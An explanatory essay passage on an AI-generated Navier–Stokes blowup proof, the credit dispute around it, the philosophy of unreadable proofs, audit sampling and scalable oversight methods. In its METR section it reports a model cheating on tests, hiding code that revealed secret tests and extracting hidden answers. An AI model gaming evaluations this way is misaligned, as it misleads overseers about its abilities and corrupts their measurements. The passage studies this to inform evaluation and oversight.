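Both sides agree that OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern Alpöge and Buckmaster. They also agree that OpenAI contacted Buckmaster on 6 September, after completing its Lean check. They disagree about how much OpenAI's researchers or agents knew before then.

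Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI had learned about his and Alpöge's approach. In the statement Willison quotes, he writes that he asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt. After some delay, he was told it had been sent in the past few days, after information about their work had reached the company. He and Alpöge had kept all their drafts in Codex, which OpenAI runs. He asked whether the model had access to those sessions or had been trained on them. OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data, but by his account he got no answer about training. He later told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" had known more than they admitted, and that "they" might mean the agents.

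OpenAI denies this. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It points out that its proofs differ significantly from theirs and that even the Euler results differ, since its own has no outside force. At first it said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. Hindustan Times reports that an internal investigation later concluded that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training".

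OpenAI and Buckmaster also describe the talks about credit differently. OpenAI says it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

The evidence doesn't settle the main question. The difference in mechanism counts against copying, and OpenAI didn't need a leak to find statements C and D, which have been public since 2000. But a hint as short as "try a smooth force" would have been enough to direct resources to the right place. The timing fits both Buckmaster's suspicion and OpenAI's account that a vague rumour prompted the effort. An outside examiner could learn much more from the prompts, the agents' logs and the training records than from either side's statements.

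The dispute affects credit and how independently the system worked. It doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

### Reception

Specialists think the proof is correct but dislike how the paper is written. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that it "is not written for humans" because it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Buckmaster called it "terribly written", and was almost as critical of the papers he and Alpöge had rushed out.

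On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Maynard and Hairer, published a statement that criticised "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard complained that the episode could have been a model of collaboration between people and AI, but people's decisions turned it into a messy battle. His objection is to OpenAI's conduct and aims, and mathematicians can share it while accepting the theorem. Later that month the Advisory Group recommended how companies should release such results.

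Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said the result, if it held up, would be the most important proof by an AI model to date "by a significant margin".

Under Clay's prize rules, a solution must first appear in a qualifying publication. Clay then waits at least two years, and considers the solution only if mathematicians have broadly come to accept it. If a journal printed the proof in January 2027, Clay couldn't consider it before January 2029. The institute has called its review "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

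### Where things stood in late November

Other people began to use the proof within weeks. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) shows how to insert a tiny copy of OpenAI's vortex into any smooth flow so that the flow breaks down at a chosen time. The extra force can be made as small as desired by one natural measure. Shrinking the vortex by a factor of m makes the required force m³ times as strong, but the force acts for 1/m² of the time, and the smaller volume contributes a factor of 1/m^(3/2) to the measure. The product is 1/√m, so a copy 10,000 times smaller needs a force only a hundredth as large by this measure. The result is a modest extension, but it shows that outsiders can build on the construction.

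Lei and Ren's rewrite of the argument is easier to follow but longer. Their two papers total more than 280 pages, compared with 166 for OpenAI's. They regard OpenAI's work as a major advance and claim no original mathematics. Nobody has yet reduced the proof to a few pages, as mathematicians did with the unit distance argument before its announcement.

The question without an outside force may also be close to an answer. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims an unforced blowup. If they are right, at least one of statements A and B is false, and mathematicians may come to see the September proof as a step toward that result. But they had not released numerical data that one key step depends on. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed the result.

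### Which meanings of "superhuman" the case supports

The case strongly supports the claim that the system solved a problem no person had solved. The theorem answers a famous open question and has a Lean proof that specialists accept. The support would remain strong even if Buckmaster's suspicion were correct, because he and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem by then, not Navier–Stokes. Support is weaker for the claim that the system did this without help, since people directed the search and the announcement doesn't include the prompts.

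The case provides almost no evidence that AI can beat the best experts on the same problems in equal time, because nobody ran such a trial. Alpöge and Buckmaster's work isn't an equal comparison, since they were working on a related problem, used AI themselves and had far less computing power.

The case gives some support to the claim that AI can match experts at greater speed, but not to the claim that it can do so at lower cost. Four days is very fast for a result of this kind. But 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would amount to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work, and would cost several million dollars. The paper is also much harder to read than a good human one, so the quality isn't equal.

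The case weakly supports the claim that AI can outproduce the whole mathematical profession. The Millennium problems are the right kind of test because mathematicians chose them in advance. In September, OpenAI tried all six open problems and announced a solution to one.

The case provides no evidence that AI is better at everything mathematicians do. People posed the question, started the approach that uses a smooth force, and are now doing most of the work of explaining the answer.

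## What a checked proof says about trusting the system

A mathematician can doubt OpenAI's account of how it found the Navier–Stokes proof and still accept the theorem. Tao says the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. But if a checked proof is as good from a careless author as from a careful one, it is weak evidence that its author was careful.

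Suppose a careful system gets 90% of its proofs right and a careless one gets 0.1% right. If each submits one proof, the checker is 900 times as likely to accept the careful system's proof. But if each can submit up to 5,000 proofs, stopping when the checker accepts one, the careless system has about a 99.3% chance of success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), assuming its attempts are independent. An accepted proof then barely helps to tell the two systems apart.

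Agents that work with Lean are closer to the second case, because they correct and recompile drafts until one passes. Their successes are good evidence that they can find proofs at a certain cost, but poor evidence that they should be believed when no checker is running.

### Can people know a theorem whose proof nobody can read?

Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases, which a computer spent over a month checking. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's story about an early talk on the proof, where listeners over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer and those under forty couldn't believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation.

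In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had changed the meaning of "proof". As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, a traditional proof convinces people, and they can survey it and formalize it. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because checking every calculation would take more than a lifetime. People instead rely on a computer run, which they trust because of their experience with hardware and software. Tymoczko concluded that the run was a kind of experiment, and that this was the first theorem people knew a posteriori, meaning partly from experience rather than by reasoning alone.

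Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the act of verifying it. A good mathematician's long proof doesn't become a different kind of thing because one reader can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that calculation has always had an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but pointed out that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

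#### Burge on memory and testimony

Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in 1998. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain his view with the example of memory. A mathematician who uses a lemma she proved this morning relies on her memory of proving it. She doesn't test her memory first or list its reliability as a premise in her paper. Burge holds that she may trust her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it. He extends this to Appel and Haken's program, because it carried out their own reasoning in steps they understood.

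Burge had defended a similar view of testimony, which *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) describes as a default entitlement to rely on the rationality of one's source. On this view, trusting the program is like taking a colleague's word for a calculation. Burge later withdrew part of the view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he came to regard it as a large mistake to think that testimony could give purely a priori knowledge, since a listener must first perceive the words. The same objection seems to apply to reading a printout. If so, Tymoczko was right that experience plays some part, but the default entitlement survives, and that is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a computer.

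This entitlement doesn't extend to every source. Burge imagines a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good track record would be a reason to believe the genius, but only the kind of reason people have for trusting a weather forecast. Duede and Davey think the same is true of language models, because nobody can say what procedure leads from the question to the answer. Suppose a neural network has never been wrong about whether four colours are enough for a graph, and it approves all of Appel and Haken's cases. That would be strong evidence for the four colour theorem, but Duede and Davey think it would not give anyone mathematical knowledge.

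One proposal is to pair an opaque AI system with a proof checker that people understand. If the system writes a formal proof and the checker accepts it, people know the theorem because of the checker, even if no human could ever read the proof. This seems right, though checkers can have bugs, as Lean's kernel did in the summer of 2026. If someone finds a relevant bug, people are no longer entitled to say they know the theorem until the proof passes a repaired checker.

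Yu (2025) argues in *Truth Without Comprehension* that if checkers also become too large for people to audit, people will need another program to check the checker, and so on without end. The best protection is to keep the last program in the chain small enough for people to audit.

#### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture shows how this can succeed. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the share filled by a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with large computer calculations. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared in 2006 without being completely certified.

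Hales started a project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, partly to bypass the referees. An international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, explain that the kernel of HOL Light, their main proof assistant, has only a few hundred lines. The main part of the proof takes about five hours to check on a laptop, and the hardest set of inequalities takes about 5,000 processor hours. At least three groups have rerun all of it, including an anonymous referee.

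The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one. They also rewrote much of the argument, so Hales and colleagues do not claim that the 1998 proof was free of errors. As with the Navier–Stokes paper, the formal check supports the theorem but doesn't show that another version of the proof is correct.

#### Truth and value

Some critics of formal proof give good reasons to want more than a checker's verdict, but these are not reasons to doubt the verdict. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do its job in mathematics. Some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable, and a correct proof may contribute nothing by itself. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, revisits PYTHIAGORA,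 an imaginary machine that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. The philosopher Yehuda Rav described it in 1999 and thought mathematicians who relied on it would lose the methods and ideas that proofs carry.

It also matters whether a proof is merely unread or too complex for people to read. The main worry in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) is proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime. The paper assumes that people can still read OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Lei and Ren's rewriting of the blowup argument supports that assumption.

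### From checked results to unchecked ones

If a hundred of a system's proofs have passed checking, and they were a random sample of its results, we can estimate how far to trust the next one without checking it. The calculation is the same one that gave an upper bound for the models that solved none of the Erdős conjectures. If a fraction p of all the results are wrong, n random ones are all correct with probability about (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So if 100 randomly drawn results all pass, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

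This rule applies only to results drawn at random, and the results with Lean proofs were not. About 156 of the 372 results behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with a Lean proof. A false theorem can't get one, barring a bug in the checker, so the 156 would contain no false theorems however many the system had produced. Using the rule with n = 156 would give a bound of 1.9%, or at most about four errors among the other 216. But if 37 of the 372 were wrong, all 37 would be among those 216, an error rate of 17%. It would be more informative to know how many results OpenAI tried and failed to formalize, and why.

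Checking the easy results first causes a similar problem even when people do the checking. Suppose 1% of a system's short proofs and 20% of its long ones are wrong. Referees who read 100 short proofs will find no errors 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). They can then fairly say that few short proofs are wrong, but they have learned nothing about the long ones.

#### Drawing an audit sample

A sound audit of a large release could go like this:

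1. **Fix the list.** *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which covers the ten results of August, ties itself to a manuscript of 1 August and one snapshot of the Lean files. Without a fixed version, a company can correct an error during the audit and nobody will count it.
2. **Define an error in advance.** A false theorem clearly counts. The auditors should also decide how to treat a true theorem with a gap in its proof and a correct answer to the wrong question.
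3. **Draw the sample by lot after the release.** Use a random number that nobody could have known beforehand, so that the company can't take special care over the results that will face a check.
4. **Referee the proof as published.** Formalizing it is not a substitute, because a model may repair a mistake on the way, as GPT-6 Astra did with the badly factored polynomial.
5. **Count everything in the sample.** If referees give up on three proofs out of 100 and pass the rest, leaving out those three suggests an error rate below about 3%. Counting them as errors raises the bound to 7.6%.
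6. **Allow for referees' mistakes.** If they catch only 80% of errors, the bound for a clean sample becomes 3/(0.8n), or 3.75% for 100 results.

If experts checked a random sample of 60 of the 216 results without a Lean proof and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that at most nine of the 216 were wrong. Checking the sample would take 90 expert-days at First Proof's pace of a day and a half per proof, compared with about 320 for all 216. Long papers would take more time, but sampling would save a similar share of it.

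The auditors should also say what they took for granted. *A Human Audit* separates reconstructed arguments from results accepted from the literature and questions left open. The bound applies only to results that the same system produced in the same way, so a new model, or the same model on harder problems, needs a new sample.

### Skill and good faith

An audit shows how often a system is wrong but not why. A system may give a wrong answer because it can't find the right one, or because a shortcut earns the same score. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

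METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on how METR scores such runs:

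| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. For instance, discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

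The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and both come from the same runs. Finding a way into a hidden test suite takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. So ability and good faith are separate, and a score that mixes them is hard to interpret. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

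The same model's score on OEIS Open doesn't have this problem, because only proofs that passed a formal checker counted. Such a score measures ability whether or not the model would have cheated given the chance, so it can't be used to tell whether the model would cheat.

### Questions without a proof checker

#### Consistency checks

Most questions outside mathematics have no proof checker like Lean. An examiner who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The examiner finds questions whose true answers must satisfy some relation, whatever those answers are, and tests whether the system's answers satisfy it. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a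 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, by checking whether its ratings of positions were consistent. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so Leela's rating should stay the same. Its ratings run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Across 200,000 such positions, the ratings before and after differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. A beginner can see that at least one of the two ratings must be badly wrong, though not which one. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate was 0%.

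Stronger play reduces these failures slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine eight times as many positions before answering, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. They also searched by evolving positions to make the contradictions worse, which found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. An examiner who tests only random cases will therefore miss many of the worst failures.

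*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how serious a contradiction between forecasts is by how much a rival could gain from it. Suppose a forecaster gives event P a 50% chance, gives Q a 60% chance if P happens, and gives a 40% chance to both happening. The first two numbers imply a 30% chance of both. Each forecast scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the conditional forecast is void if P doesn't happen. A rival who answers 53.5%, 65.2% and 34.8% then beats the forecaster's total score by about 0.011 in every possible outcome. The rival can calculate these answers from the forecaster's numbers without knowing anything about the events.

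Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A chess program that rated every position 0 would pass all the tests given to Leela, though its ratings would be useless. Fluri and colleagues point out that finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none. Fixing one kind of contradiction also may not fix others. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but developers of newer models can also train away the particular contradictions that examiners look for.

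When a mathematical claim comes without a proof, an examiner can ask a model to prove it in one session and disprove it in another. If the model produces both a supposed proof and a supposed disproof, at least one of them is wrong.

#### Training systems to be checkable

Another approach is to train a strong system to write answers that a weaker one can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems. They sometimes rewarded a prover model for correct solutions that a small verifier model accepted, and sometimes for wrong solutions that fooled it. They then retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure more accurately judged the solutions the prover wrote when rewarded for correct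 ones. Training the prover for correct answers alone had made its solutions harder for people to check. But the verifier learned from problems with known answers, so the method can't be applied directly to open problems. Someone would have to show that what the verifier learns on easy problems carries over to hard ones.

#### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Suppose they disagree about a proof with a million steps. The critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has to examine only one step. This works if the critic knows where the error is. But a wrong argument may be so tangled that an honest critic can tell it is wrong but can't locate the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen,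 Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes rules under which the honest side can still win with about as much computing as its opponent. The result is theoretical and assumes that the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability.

Experiments give a mixed picture of whether weaker judges can assess stronger systems:

- Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had debaters argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and model judges 76%, compared with 48%.
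- Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything, as with mathematics questions, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.
- Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, modelled a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system. With 400 Elo points between the weakest and the strongest, they estimated a success rate of about 52% for debate and 9% to 14% for three other tasks.

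The mathematics result matters most here because, on an open problem, the judge has the whole proof but lacks the ability to assess it. OpenProblemBench's AI judges, all weaker solvers than GPT-6 Astra, were in the same position in 2026 when they disagreed about Astra's solutions.

### Proofs that a system is safe

Since a checked proof doesn't depend on trust in its author, some researchers want powerful AI systems to supply proofs that their actions are safe. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the model is right. The proof can also bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Britain's Advanced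 Research and Invention Agency has since funded a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI.

Guarantees of this kind already exist for software. Hales and colleagues compare the size of the Kepler project with that of a verified compiler and a verified operating system kernel. But a program's specification refers mostly to other software, which engineers can describe exactly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson raises the main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, which is that people can't describe the physical world, or what counts as harm, nearly as well.

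A proof that a self-driving car is safe can mislead if the model of the road is wrong or the specification is incomplete. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a stops in v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second on a dry road, with a = 8 m/s², that is 25 metres. A verifier can prove that a car which always leaves 30 metres clear, and brakes at once, never hits a stationary obstacle. On ice, where a may be 1 m/s², the car needs 200 metres. The proof would still be valid, but the car would crash because the model assumed a dry road. The specification "never hit anything" is also incomplete, because it is satisfied by a car that never moves and by one that brakes hard enough to injure its passengers.

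Misformalization is also a risk when the statement to be proved is about safety, and it is harder to detect there. For Navier–Stokes, reviewers could compare the Lean statement with a text Fefferman had already written. Nobody has written a comparable text for "causes no serious harm", and no library like Mathlib defines the terms such a text would need.

Supporters of the approach reasonably answer that they can use cautious models, such as one that assumes every road may be icy, and start with narrow tasks whose physics engineers already know well. But caution can make a system impractical, since few people would use a car that needs 200 metres of clear road in summer. And for a system that acts across a whole economy, nobody knows which assumptions would be cautious enough.

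A proof is also only as strong as its weakest assumption. Suppose engineers prove that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million if their model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. They can then guarantee only that the overall chance of a disaster is below about 1%. AI systems that easily write long formal proofs could lower the one-in-a-million figure, but that would hardly change the overall bound.
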